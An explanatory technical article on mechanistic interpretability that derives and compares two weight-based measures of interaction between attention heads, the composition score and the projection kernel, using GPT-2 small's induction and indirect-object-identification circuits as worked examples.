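# Composition scores and projection kernels as weight-based measures of interaction between attention heads

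## How one attention head's output reaches another head

The composition score and the projection kernel measure how strongly one attention head in a transformer could influence a later one. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, and attention heads are the parts that carry information from one word of a text to another. Researchers compute both measures from the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, without running the model on any text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the composition score. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) proposed the projection kernel, an older measure of overlap between subspaces, as an alternative for comparing heads. Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability,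 the attempt to work out what a network computes by examining its internals.

An attention head's output reaches a head in another layer only through a vector that all the model's components share.

### The residual stream and a head's four matrices

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector of length d. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the work on these scores, d is 768. This vector starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position, and each of the model's 12 layers then adds its output to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and later layers receive information from earlier ones only through this sum.

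Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, followed by a feed-forward block that works on one position at a time. Only the heads move information between positions. A head has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V each have 64 rows and 768 columns, so they map a residual stream vector to length 64, the head dimension. The output matrix W_O has 768 rows and 64 columns, so it maps a vector of length 64 back to length 768. $x_i$ denotes the residual stream vector at position i. The head works in three steps.

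1. It takes the dot product of the query $W_Q x_i$ with the key $W_K x_j$ of each position j up to i, and divides by 8, the square root of 64. These numbers are the attention logits.
2. A softmax function turns the logits for position i into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. This is the attention pattern.
3. It adds up the value vectors $W_V x_j$ in those proportions, multiplies by $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

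Elhage and colleagues rewrote these steps in a way that brings out how few of the matrices act alone. Apart from the constant 8, the logit is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, so queries and keys matter only through the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, the QK matrix. The output is $W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij} x_j$, so values and outputs matter only through $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the OV matrix. The QK matrix fixes where the head attends and the OV matrix fixes what it copies from there. Each is a 768-by-768 matrix, but of rank 64 at most, since everything has to squeeze through a vector of 64 numbers. (Papers and code libraries differ on which of these matrices they write transposed, which is a common source of confusion when one compares formulas.)

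"Reading" and "writing" are shorthand for these multiplications. A head reads through W_Q, W_K and W_V and writes through W_O, and each of these matrices reads from or writes to a subspace of at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. If a later head reads only directions at right angles to those an earlier head writes, no information passes between them. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads can easily avoid interacting in this way. But the 144 heads of GPT-2 small can't all do so at once, because they have 9,216 output dimensions between them and the stream has only 768. Some overlap is therefore bound to occur between unrelated heads.

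### A pair of heads that work together

The best understood case of one head feeding another is the induction circuit. Suppose a text has "Jane" at position 10, "Austen" at position 11, and "Jane" again at position 50, with each name a single token. A model with an induction circuit will then give "Austen" a higher probability as the next token, even if it doesn't know the name. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and it raises the probability of that following token.

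A single head can't do this alone. At position 50, the head has to attend to position 11, but the token there is "Austen", which doesn't resemble "Jane". An earlier head, called a previous token head, attends from every position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward, so the residual stream at position 11 also contains information about "Jane". The induction head's key at position 11 uses this information, and its query at position 50, built from "Jane", matches that key. Olsson and colleagues report that induction heads appear in two-layer attention-only models but never in one-layer ones.

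### What the target head receives

The same story in algebra shows which products of weights matter. Call the earlier head the source head and the later one the target head, and mark the target's matrices with a prime. The source head adds $o_i = W_{OV} \sum_k A_{ik} x_k$ to the residual stream at position i, so the target head's input there is $x_i + o_i$. Its attention logit between positions i and j becomes

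$$(x_i + o_i)^\top W'_{QK} (x_j + o_j) = x_i^\top W'_{QK} x_j + o_i^\top W'_{QK} x_j + x_i^\top W'_{QK} o_j + o_i^\top W'_{QK} o_j .$$

The first term on the right would be there without the source head. In the second, the source head's output sits on the query side. Filling in the formula for $o_i$ gives

$$o_i^\top W'_{QK} x_j = \sum_k A_{ik}\, x_k^\top \left( W_{OV}^\top W'_{QK} \right) x_j .$$

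The matrix in brackets, transposed, is $W_{QK}'^{\top} W_{OV}$. This is Q-composition: the source head changes what the target head's query matches. The third term has the source head on the key side,

$$x_i^\top W'_{QK} o_j = \sum_k A_{jk}\, x_i^\top \left( W'_{QK} W_{OV} \right) x_k ,$$

and its matrix, $W'_{QK} W_{OV}$, is the one for K-composition. The induction circuit lives here. With i = 50, j = 11 and k = 10, the previous token head makes $A_{11,10}$ close to one, and what remains is $x_{50}^\top (W'_{QK} W_{OV}) x_{10}$, with "Jane" on both sides. For the circuit to work, the product has to give a large positive number whenever the two tokens are the same, whatever the token is.

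The fourth term contains the source head's OV matrix twice, once on each side. Yamagiwa and colleagues omit this term and consider only the second and third. That is reasonable for comparing two heads, but in a full model the fourth term also contains a cross-product for every pair of source heads in the layer.

That leaves the target head's own output. If $A'$ is its attention pattern, it writes

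$$\sum_j A'_{ij} W'_{OV} (x_j + o_j) = \sum_j A'_{ij} W'_{OV} x_j + \sum_j \sum_k A'_{ij} A_{jk} \left( W'_{OV} W_{OV} \right) x_k .$$

The last product, $W'_{OV} W_{OV}$, describes V-composition. V-composition changes what information the target head moves, while Q- and K-composition change where it attends. Elhage and colleagues call the V-composed pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern (the product of the two heads' patterns) and its own OV matrix. In the two-layer model they analyzed, removing all virtual heads had little effect on the model's predictions, but they suspected that larger models would use them more.

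The expansion ignores the feed-forward blocks and layer normalization, which rescales each layer's input from the residual stream. Omitting the feed-forward blocks is a serious problem for GPT-2 small, because their nonlinear functions can change a source head's output before it reaches the target head, and no product of the two heads' matrices captures that change. The expansion also covers only the direct route between two heads, but heads in the layers between them can pass a signal on.

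### Matrices as sets of channels

Each kind of composition is represented by a 768-by-768 product of matrices, which a score reduces to one number. The standard tool for analyzing such a matrix is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into separate channels. Each channel reads the input along one direction, multiplies it by a strength called a singular value, and writes the result along another direction. These directions are called singular vectors. The read directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the write directions.

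Take the two-by-two matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ -4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying M by the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) gives (10, 0), and multiplying it by (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to the first, gives (0, 5). So M has one channel of strength 10 that writes along the first axis and one of strength 5 that writes along the second, though this isn't obvious from its four entries.

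The Frobenius norm measures the size of the whole matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here that sum is 36 + 64 + 16 + 9 = 125, so the norm is about 11.2. The squared singular values have the same sum, 100 + 25. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that the norm is also the typical (root-mean-square) length of the output when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

Suppose a second matrix is applied to the output of M. If it keeps only the first coordinate, the product has Frobenius norm 10, and if it keeps only the second, the norm is 5. In both cases the second matrix overlaps with the output of M in exactly one dimension, but the first product is twice as large because M writes more strongly along the first axis. The composition score and the projection kernel differ mainly in whether they take that strength into account.

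An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such channels with a strength above zero. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) therefore treats a head as a sum of 64 matrices, each with one read direction and one write direction.

### The IOI circuit

To test any score, researchers need pairs of heads that they already know interact from other evidence. Most tests take these pairs from the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, a group of 26 heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* and sorted its heads into seven classes: previous token, duplicate token, induction, S-inhibition, name mover, negative name mover and backup name mover heads.

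Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record the first one's position. Induction heads, with the help of previous token heads, produce much the same signal. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this signal into the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. Negative name movers make the name they attend to less likely to be the output. Disabling the ordinary name movers reduces the model's preference for the right name by only 5 percent, because backup name movers, which otherwise do little copying, take over.

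The circuit contains all three kinds of composition, and Merullo and colleagues picked one example of each. In the usual notation, L3H0 is head 0 of layer 3, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

- **K-composition:** previous token heads feed the keys of induction heads. Wang and colleagues found two such sources, L4H11 and L2H2.
- **V-composition:** the duplicate token head L3H0 feeds the values of the S-inhibition head L7H9.
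- **Q-composition:** the S-inhibition heads L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 feed the queries of name movers such as L9H9.

Heads in the same class can use different kinds of composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a second design for an induction head, in which the earlier head's output affects the induction head's query. In the Jane Austen example, a duplicate token head at position 50 would write the position of the first "Jane", and the induction head would turn this into a query that matches the position after it. This is possible in GPT-2 small, where the residual stream contains position vectors. Wang and colleagues looked for earlier heads affecting the induction heads' queries in the IOI task, but found no significant effect.

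### Why use weights alone

Wang and colleagues found these links by path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the path to one chosen input of a later head. If the model's preference for the right name fell, the path mattered. Path patching measures causal effects, including those that pass through the feed-forward blocks. However, it requires a task, a set of sentences (theirs came from 15 templates) and a measure of success, and its results apply to that task. Tests on IOI sentences would not reveal two heads that interact only on computer code.

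Computing a score from the weights doesn't require running the model, so one can score all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small together (66 pairs of layers, with 144 head pairs each). There is some reason to expect the weights to show how heads work together, at least in simple settings. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a modified transformer on a minimal version of the induction task and found a fairly simple structure in the weight matrices that implement the induction head. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weight space, and in their experiments 3 of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head.

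A drawback of weight-based measures is that they leave out the attention patterns. In the formulas above, every product of weights is multiplied by some $A_{ik}$ or $A_{jk}$, which depends on the text. A previous token head attends one step back on almost any input, so its product with an induction head's QK matrix is in use nearly all the time, but a duplicate token head has no repetition to signal until a token repeats.

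## The composition score

Q-, K- and V-composition each come down to one product of two weight matrices, with the source head's OV matrix on the right. The composition score is the size of that product relative to the sizes of the two matrices in it. With S for the source head's matrix and T for the target head's, it is

$$\mathrm{CS}(T,S)=\frac{\lVert TS\rVert_F}{\lVert T\rVert_F\,\lVert S\rVert_F},$$

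where the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm. S is $W_{OV}$ every time, and T depends on which input of the target head is at issue.

| Pairing | Kind of composition | T |
|---|---|---|
| OQ | Q-composition | $W_{QK}'^{\top}$ |
| OK | K-composition | $W'_{QK}$ |
| OV | V-composition | $W'_{OV}$ |

Elhage and colleagues wrote out these three ratios to explain a diagram of a two-layer model. By default, they subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes. Yamagiwa and colleagues took the name "composition score" from Merullo and colleagues.

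The OQ and OK scores both use the source head's OV matrix and the target head's QK matrix. They differ only in whether the QK matrix is transposed, which determines whether its query side or its key side multiplies the source head's output. The target head's key weights therefore affect its OQ score as well as its OK score, and the source head's value weights affect all three scores.

The first published scores contained an error caused by the order of multiplication. To save time, the software that Elhage and colleagues used moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other, which preserves the trace and nonzero eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. For example, let M be the matrix from the previous section, and let P be the matrix that keeps the first coordinate of a vector and sets the second to zero. Both PM and MP have eigenvalues 6 and 0, but the norm of PM is 10 and the norm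 of MP is about 7.2. For K-composition, the software had in effect measured how far the target head's query draws on the subspace that the source head had moved information into. An induction head's query should draw on that subspace, so the faulty score picked out induction circuits and filtered out other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram, which Elhage and colleagues added later, shows more composition in the model than the original did.

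### Dividing by the norms

Elhage and colleagues gave no explicit reason for the division. Yamagiwa and colleagues describe it as a way to remove differences in overall scale. It does this exactly, because doubling every entry of S doubles both the numerator and the denominator. In GPT-2 small, the norm of the QK matrices is large in layer 0 and falls with depth, while the norm of the OV matrices gradually rises. Without the division, the ranking of head pairs would partly reflect which layers the heads come from.

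The division also removes information about how strongly a head writes. If two source heads write in the same directions but one writes ten times as strongly, its direct contribution to the target head's attention logits is ten times as large for the same inputs and attention pattern, yet both heads get the same composition score. The score measures how well two matrices align, so a pair with a high score can still have a small effect.

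Yamagiwa and colleagues suspect that the normalization doesn't work as intended. Across the 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, they found that the OV score tends to fall as its denominator grows, with a rank correlation of −0.386, and they concluded that large norms can suppress the score. But rescaling a matrix doesn't change the score, so size alone can't be the cause. Heads with large OV norms must also differ in the directions they use or in how they distribute their strength across them. Depth could explain this difference, since OV norms rise with depth and the pairs with the largest denominators therefore tend to come from late layers. The correlation is a good reason to be careful when comparing OV scores across layers, but it doesn't show that the normalization fails.

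### Why the score lies between 0 and 1

Each entry of TS is the dot product of a row of T with a column of S. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a dot product is at most the product of the two squared lengths. Summing over all rows $t_i$ and columns $s_j$ gives

$$\lVert TS\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i,j}(t_i\cdot s_j)^2\;\le\;\sum_{i,j}\lVert t_i\rVert^2\lVert s_j\rVert^2=\lVert T\rVert_F^2\,\lVert S\rVert_F^2 .$$

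The ratio therefore can't exceed 1, and it can't be negative because norms aren't. (If either matrix is zero, Yamagiwa and colleagues set the score to 0.)

By the same inequality, a score of 0 requires every row of T to be orthogonal to every column of S, so the target head reads nothing the source head writes. A score of 1 requires equality for every row and column, which happens only if all the nonzero rows of T and all the nonzero columns of S lie along one line. The target head then reads exactly the direction that the source head writes, and both matrices have only one channel, so a head with two or more working channels can never score 1.

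### The score as a weighted average

The singular value decomposition shows what lies between the extremes. Write the source matrix as a sum of channels, each reading along $v_j$ and writing along $u_j$ with strength $\sigma_j$, and the target matrix as a sum of channels reading along $r_i$ and writing along $y_i$ with strength $\tau_i$:

$$S=\sum_j \sigma_j\,u_j v_j^\top,\qquad T=\sum_i \tau_i\,y_i r_i^\top .$$

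Multiplying the two sums gives a term for every combination of a source channel and a target channel,

$$TS=\sum_{i,j}\tau_i\sigma_j\,(r_i\cdot u_j)\;y_i v_j^\top .$$

All these vectors have length one, so $r_i\cdot u_j$ is the cosine of the angle $\theta_{ij}$ between a direction that the target head reads and a direction that the source head writes. The $y_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_j$, so the squared norm of the sum is the sum of the squared coefficients. Dividing by the squared norms of T and S gives the form that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive:

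$$\mathrm{CS}^2=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\cos^2\theta_{ij},\qquad a_i=\frac{\tau_i^2}{\sum_k\tau_k^2},\quad b_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}.$$

The weight $b_j$ is channel j's share of the source head's total squared strength, and $a_i$ is the same for the target head. For two heads in GPT-2 small the sum has 64 × 64 = 4,096 terms, and the weights $a_i b_j$ add up to one. The squared composition score is thus a weighted average of squared cosines. (This is also a second proof that it lies between 0 and 1.)

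In the two-dimensional example, M has strengths 10 and 5, so its channels have shares of 0.8 and 0.2. A target that keeps only the first coordinate scores √0.8, or about 0.89, and one that keeps only the second scores √0.2, or about 0.45. Yamagiwa and colleagues object to this weighting because a few strong directions can dominate the score and hide how much the two subspaces overlap overall. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose, since a target reading the first axis receives twice as large a signal as one reading the second when inputs excite both channels equally.

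Neither $v_j$ nor $y_i$ appears in the final formula, so the score depends on how the source head's output directions overlap with the target head's input directions, but not on what the source head reads or what the target head does with the result. In the induction circuit, the product of matrices has to match each token with itself. Rotating the query side of the induction head's QK matrix would destroy this match, and reversing the sign of the whole matrix would make the head avoid the tokens it should attend to, but neither change would affect the OK score. Elhage and colleagues noted that large K-composition gives no reason to expect it to be positive, and they checked the signs separately using the eigenvalues of the composed matrix.

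### Inputs with no preferred direction

Yamagiwa and colleagues also criticize the score by way of the Frobenius norm's meaning as a typical output length. Let x be a random vector with no preferred direction, scaled so that the average of $xx^\top$ is the identity matrix. For any matrix N,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Nx\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}\!\left(N^\top N\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\right)=\operatorname{tr}(N^\top N)=\lVert N\rVert_F^2 .$$

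Suppose the source head receives such an x. Its output Sx has typical length $\lVert S\rVert_F$, and TSx has typical length $\lVert TS\rVert_F$, so T multiplies the length of the source head's outputs by $\lVert TS\rVert_F/\lVert S\rVert_F$. Applied directly to x, which has typical length $\sqrt{d}$, T would multiply the length by $\lVert T\rVert_F/\sqrt{d}$. The first factor divided by the second is $\sqrt{d}\cdot\mathrm{CS}$, which is about 27.7 times the score in GPT-2 small. A score of 1/8, for example, means that T amplifies the source head's output about 3.5 times as much as it amplifies a vector in a random direction.

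For Q- and K-composition, the output of $TS$ enters an attention logit through a dot product with a second residual stream vector. If that vector also has no preferred direction and is independent of the first, $\lVert TS\rVert_F$ is the typical size of the source head's contribution to the logit before the division by 8.

Real residual stream vectors have preferred directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues cite earlier measurements showing this and point out that the score does not account for it. Suppose that, on average, nine tenths of the squared length of M's inputs lies along its weaker read direction, (−0.8, 0.6), and one tenth along its stronger one. The average squared output is then 0.1 × 100 = 10 along the first axis and 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 along the second. A target that reads the second axis receives the larger signal, although its composition score is still half that of a target that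 reads the first.

Correcting the score for inputs that favor some directions is mathematically simple. If the average of $xx^\top$ is a matrix C, the typical length of TSx is $\lVert TSC^{1/2}\rVert_F$, which could replace the numerator, with the denominator adjusted to match. But estimating C requires running the model on text, and the result would depend on the text chosen. The plain score avoids that choice by assuming that all directions are equally common.

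### How the ceiling depends on the pair

Take two heads with 64 channels each, all equally strong, and let the target head read exactly the subspace that the source head writes. No two such heads could overlap more. Every share is 1/64, so every weight in the average is 1/64². Each read direction lies entirely within the write subspace, so its squared cosines with the 64 write directions add up to 1, and all 4,096 squared cosines add up to 64. Hence

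$$\mathrm{CS}^2=\frac{64}{64^2}=\frac{1}{64},\qquad \mathrm{CS}=\frac18 .$$

Two perfectly aligned matrices with one channel each score 1. If both heads spread their strength evenly over r channels, their highest possible score is $1/\sqrt r$, which is 0.5 for four channels and 0.25 for sixteen. If the target head spreads its strength evenly over 64 channels, the score for identical subspaces is 1/8 no matter how the source head distributes its own.

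The channels of a real head differ in strength, so the maximum score varies between pairs, and a pair that shares fewer dimensions can score higher. In a second pair, each head might put half its squared strength into one channel and divide the rest equally among the other 63. If the two strong channels line up perfectly and everything else is at right angles, this pair shares one dimension out of 64 but scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, four times as much as the pair that shares all 64. A reader cannot tell from the scores alone which pair is a poor match between concentrated heads and which is a perfect match between even ones.

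### Axioms for a composition measure

One way to avoid this problem is to decide what scores of 0 and 1 should mean before looking for a formula. Two conditions seem natural.

- The measure is 1 exactly when T maps no nonzero output of S to zero, so that nothing the source head writes is lost on the target head.
- The measure is 0 exactly when T maps every output of S to zero.

A third condition is looser: the measure should vary smoothly, and more overlap should give a higher value. A simple candidate is the fraction of the source head's write dimensions that the target head doesn't ignore completely,

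$$C(T,S)=1-\frac{\dim(\operatorname{im}S\cap\ker T)}{\dim(\operatorname{im}S)},$$

where im S is the set of all possible outputs of S, and ker T is the set of vectors that T maps to zero. This satisfies the first two conditions, and it rises as the overlap grows.

It is useless for trained heads, though, because almost every pair gets the value 1, including unrelated pairs. An OV matrix of rank 64 writes to a 64-dimensional subspace, and a target matrix of rank 64 maps a 704-dimensional subspace to zero. These dimensions add up to exactly 768, the dimension of the whole space, and two subspaces in general position meet only at the origin unless their dimensions add up to more than that. The ranks appear to be full in trained models. Yamagiwa and colleagues estimated the rank of each attention weight matrix in GPT-2 small from its singular values and found the assumption of full rank reasonably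 well supported. Preliminary work by Nick Turner and Jack Strand suggested the same for GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two open models from the research group EleutherAI.

No smooth measure can satisfy both conditions for matrices of this size. If two heads are at exact right angles, the second condition requires the value 0. After a tiny random change to the weights, the subspaces are in general position, no nonzero output of S goes exactly to zero, and the first condition requires the value 1. A smooth measure can't jump from 0 to 1 over such a small change. The problem is the first condition, which depends only on whether the target head receives anything from each direction, when what matters in a trained network is how much it receives.

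The composition score satisfies the second condition but not the first, so the top of its scale has no fixed meaning. The score varies smoothly for nonzero matrices.

### A tighter denominator

Turner and Strand proposed a change that restores part of that meaning. Their version replaces the product of the two norms with the largest value that $\lVert TS\rVert_F$ could take for matrices with the given singular values:

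$$\frac{\lVert TS\rVert_F}{\sqrt{\sum_i \tau_i^2\sigma_i^2}},$$

with both sets of singular values sorted from largest to smallest. In February 2023, a note added to the paper by Elhage and colleagues listed a preliminary investigation by Turner among the follow-up research on head composition.

The bound follows from the weighted average. The squared cosines form a 64-by-64 grid, with a row for each read direction of the target head and a column for each write direction of the source head. The squared cosines between a unit vector and a set of orthogonal directions sum to at most 1, so no row or column can exceed that total. Under that limit, the weighted sum is largest when the strongest read direction coincides with the strongest write direction, the second strongest with the second strongest, and so on. The grid then has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the weighted sum equals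 $\sum_i\tau_i^2\sigma_i^2$.

If each head's 64 strengths are all different, as one would expect of learned weights, only this arrangement gives a score of 1, so the heads must use the same directions and rank them in the same order of strength. Equal strengths allow other arrangements. For example, if all of the target head's strengths are equal, any source head that writes to exactly the same subspace scores 1, because there is no order to match.

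The new denominator raises the scores of both pairs described earlier. The evenly spread heads with identical subspaces go from 1/8 to 1, so a perfect match no longer gets a low score. The concentrated heads that share a single dimension go from 0.5 to about 0.99, because nearly all of their achievable product came from the strong channel. The new score ranks the pairs more reasonably, but it still barely reflects how many dimensions they share.

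The score depends on the order of the strengths as well as on the directions. Suppose a source head writes along two axes with strengths 10 and 5, and a target head reads the same axes with strengths 5 and 10. The product has two channels of strength 50, and its norm is about 71. The best arrangement would have strengths 100 and 25, with a norm of about 103, so the pair scores 0.69 even though the subspaces are identical. The lower score is sensible for a measure of signal strength, since the target head reads weakly what the source head writes strongly.

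For pairs with the same two sets of singular values, the new denominator multiplies every score by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. In the example with M, the scores of 0.89 and 0.45 become 1 and 0.5. The ranking can change only between pairs whose singular values are distributed differently, which could affect any list of top-scoring pairs in GPT-2 small. A target head can also score 1 without receiving everything, as the target that keeps M's first coordinate does while ignoring the second.

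Computing the singular values costs more than computing the norms, but the cost is modest. Each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small needs two decompositions, one for its QK matrix and one for its OV matrix, and these serve all 28,512 scores (transposing a matrix doesn't change its singular values). Nor does one need to decompose the full 768-by-768 matrices. A post on the forum LessWrong, *spectral taxonomy of qk circuits in transformer models*, describes a shortcut for QK matrices. It decomposes the query and key weights separately, as

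$$W_Q^\top=U_Q\Sigma_Q V_Q^\top,\qquad W_K^\top=U_K\Sigma_K V_K^\top,$$

so that

$$W_{QK}=U_Q\left(\Sigma_Q V_Q^\top V_K\Sigma_K\right)U_K^\top .$$

Because $U_Q$ and $U_K$ have orthonormal columns, the QK matrix has the same nonzero singular values as the 64-by-64 matrix in brackets. Using the smaller matrix saves more computation in larger models. The full QK matrix of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 16,384 rows and columns. The same method works for OV matrices, with $W_O$ and $W_V^\top$ in place of the query and key weights.

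## The projection kernel and where it ranks pairs differently

The projection kernel (PK) measures how closely the subspace that a source head can write to lines up with the subspace that a target head can read. The composition score also depends on how strongly each head uses the directions in its subspace, but PK counts a direction that a head barely uses as much as its strongest one. PK therefore has the same maximum for every pair of heads, unlike the composition score. However, two pairs can have the same PK even if one passes on a signal a hundred times as large as the other.

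### Principal angles

One angle describes how two lines through the origin differ. Two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space need two angles. The first is zero because the planes always share a line, and the second is the tilt between them. Principal angles extend this idea to subspaces of any dimension. Camille Jordan introduced them in 1875, and in 1936 Harold Hotelling brought their cosines into statistics as canonical correlations, which measure the relationship between two sets of variables.

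Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the source head's write subspace and $\mathcal{R}$ the target head's read subspace, each with m dimensions (64 in GPT-2 small). Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, define the angles one after another:

$$\cos\theta_k=\max_{w\in\mathcal{W},\;r\in\mathcal{R}} w\cdot r ,$$

where w and r have length one, w is at right angles to the earlier choices $w_1,\dots,w_{k-1}$, and r is at right angles to $r_1,\dots,r_{k-1}$. In other words, one first finds the direction in each subspace that comes closest to the other subspace. The angle between these two directions is $\theta_1$. One then sets both directions aside, searches among the directions at right angles to them, and continues until none are left. Two heads in GPT-2 small have 64 such angles, from the smallest to the largest, all between 0 and 90 degrees. The directions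 found on the way are not always unique, but the angles are.

A single matrix decomposition replaces this search. Let U be a 768-by-64 matrix whose columns are an orthonormal basis of $\mathcal{W}$ (they have length one and are at right angles to one another), and let U′ be the same for $\mathcal{R}$. Every unit vector in $\mathcal{W}$ has the form Ug, where g is a unit vector of length 64, and every unit vector in $\mathcal{R}$ has the form U′g′. Their dot product is

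$$w\cdot r=g^\top\left(U^\top U'\right)g' .$$

The largest value this can take is the largest singular value of $U^\top U'$. Requiring later vectors to be at right angles to earlier ones yields the other singular values in descending order. So the cosines of the 64 principal angles are the singular values of the 64-by-64 matrix $U^\top U'$.

Björck and Golub warn that this method is inaccurate for very small angles. The cosine hardly changes when the angle is near zero, so a tiny rounding error in the cosine becomes a much larger error in the angle. They compute small angles from sines instead. PK uses only the cosines, so this problem doesn't affect it.

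### From angles to a score

Hamm and Lee (2008), in *Grassmann Discriminant Analysis*, used PK to classify images. Photographs of one face under different lighting lie close to a subspace of low dimension, so a program can recognize a person by comparing subspaces instead of comparing every photograph with every other. PK is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles, which one can also write in two other ways:

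$$\mathrm{PK}(\mathcal{W},\mathcal{R})=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i=\lVert U^\top U'\rVert_F^2=\operatorname{tr}(PP') .$$

The second form follows from the first because the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values. In the third form, $P=UU^\top$ is the orthogonal projection matrix onto $\mathcal{W}$, and $P'=U'U'^\top$ is the one onto $\mathcal{R}$. Each subspace has only one such matrix, so PK doesn't depend on which orthonormal bases we choose. It is 0 when the two subspaces are orthogonal and $m$ when they are identical.

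Hamm and Lee compared PK with three other measures, which use only the smallest angle, only the largest angle, or the product of all the squared cosines. They concluded that the best choice depends on how the angles are distributed, and that a distance based on PK falls between the two that use a single angle. The alternatives seem poorly suited to attention heads. The smallest-angle measure would give the highest possible score to any two heads that share one direction. The largest-angle measure and the product would both give the lowest possible score if even one of the 64 angles were a right angle.

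Yamagiwa and colleagues apply PK to the output weights of the source head and the query, key or value weights of the target head. The steps for the OQ pairing in GPT-2 small are as follows.

1. Take the source head's $W_O$ and the transpose of the target head's $W_Q$. Both have 768 rows and 64 columns.
2. Compute an orthonormal basis for the columns of each, for example with a QR decomposition, which builds one from the columns in turn. This gives U and U′.
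3. Multiply to get the 64-by-64 matrix $U^\top U'$. Its entries are the dot products of the basis vectors.
4. Square all 4,096 entries and add them up.

The total equals the sum of the squared singular values, so computing each singular value is necessary only for finding the individual angles. Each of the 144 heads has four weight matrices, which gives 576 bases that can be reused for every pair of heads.

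PK does not depend on the lengths of the weight vectors, as a three-dimensional example shows. Suppose the source head's output matrix has columns (2, 0, 0) and (5, 1, 0), and the target head's query matrix has rows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 4). The source then has an orthonormal basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the target has (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The dot products between the two bases form a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.6, so PK is 1² + 0.6² = 1.36, and the principal angles are 0 and about 53 degrees. Multiplying either query row by 100 would not change any of these values.

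Unlike the OQ composition score, PK for this pairing doesn't depend on the source head's value weights or the target head's key weights. The product $W_OW_V$ can write to the same subspace as $W_O$ alone if $W_V$ has full rank. Changing $W_V$ then alters only how strongly the head writes in each direction of that subspace. Yamagiwa and colleagues prove that PK has the same value whether one computes it from the single weight matrices or from the QK and OV matrices. The two scores therefore compare the same pair of subspaces and differ only in how they weight the directions within them.

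### Counting shared dimensions

When both bases are drawn from one orthonormal basis $b_1,\dots,b_{768}$ of the residual stream, PK is the number of dimensions the two subspaces share. Each dot product between a vector the source head writes to and a vector the target head reads is 1 if the two are the same and 0 otherwise, so the sum of the squares is the number of vectors that appear in both bases.

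The 64-dimensional subspaces of two trained heads in a 768-dimensional space usually have no direction exactly in common, and PK adds up their partial overlaps. A PK of 16 could mean that the heads share 16 directions and the other 48 are orthogonal, or that they share no direction and all 64 principal angles are 60 degrees, since the squared cosine of 60 degrees is 0.25. Unrelated subspaces of this size have an average PK of 64²/768, or about 5.3, so a PK of 5 doesn't indicate five shared dimensions.

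PK is easier to interpret when divided by m. If the source head's output is equally likely to point in any direction of its write subspace, PK/m is the average share of the output's squared length that lies in the target head's read subspace. When m = 64, a PK of 16 means an average share of a quarter, regardless of how the angles between the two subspaces are distributed.

PK reaches its fixed maximum of 64 only when the two subspaces are identical, so a reader can tell a perfect match from a single shared direction without knowing how either head distributes its strength, which the composition score does not allow. In the earlier example, the evenly spread heads with identical subspaces have a composition score of 1/8 and a PK of 64, while the concentrated heads that share a single direction have a composition score of 0.5 and a PK of 1.

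### The composition score with equal strengths

PK is closely related to the composition score, as Yamagiwa and colleagues show by applying the composition score to the two projection matrices. A projection matrix leaves vectors in its subspace unchanged and removes everything at right angles to it, so it has m channels of strength 1. Its squared Frobenius norm is therefore m. The squared norm of the product is

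$$\lVert P'P\rVert_F^2=\operatorname{tr}(PP'P'P)=\operatorname{tr}(PP')=\mathrm{PK}(\mathcal{W},\mathcal{R}),$$

because projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once. Dividing by the two squared norms gives

$$\mathrm{CS}(P',P)^2=\frac{\mathrm{PK}(\mathcal{W},\mathcal{R})}{m^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{PK}(\mathcal{W},\mathcal{R})=\bigl(m\,\mathrm{CS}(P',P)\bigr)^2 .$$

If every nonzero singular value in both matrices is set to 1, the squared composition score equals PK/m². This changes the squared score from a weighted average of 4,096 squared cosines to an unweighted one.

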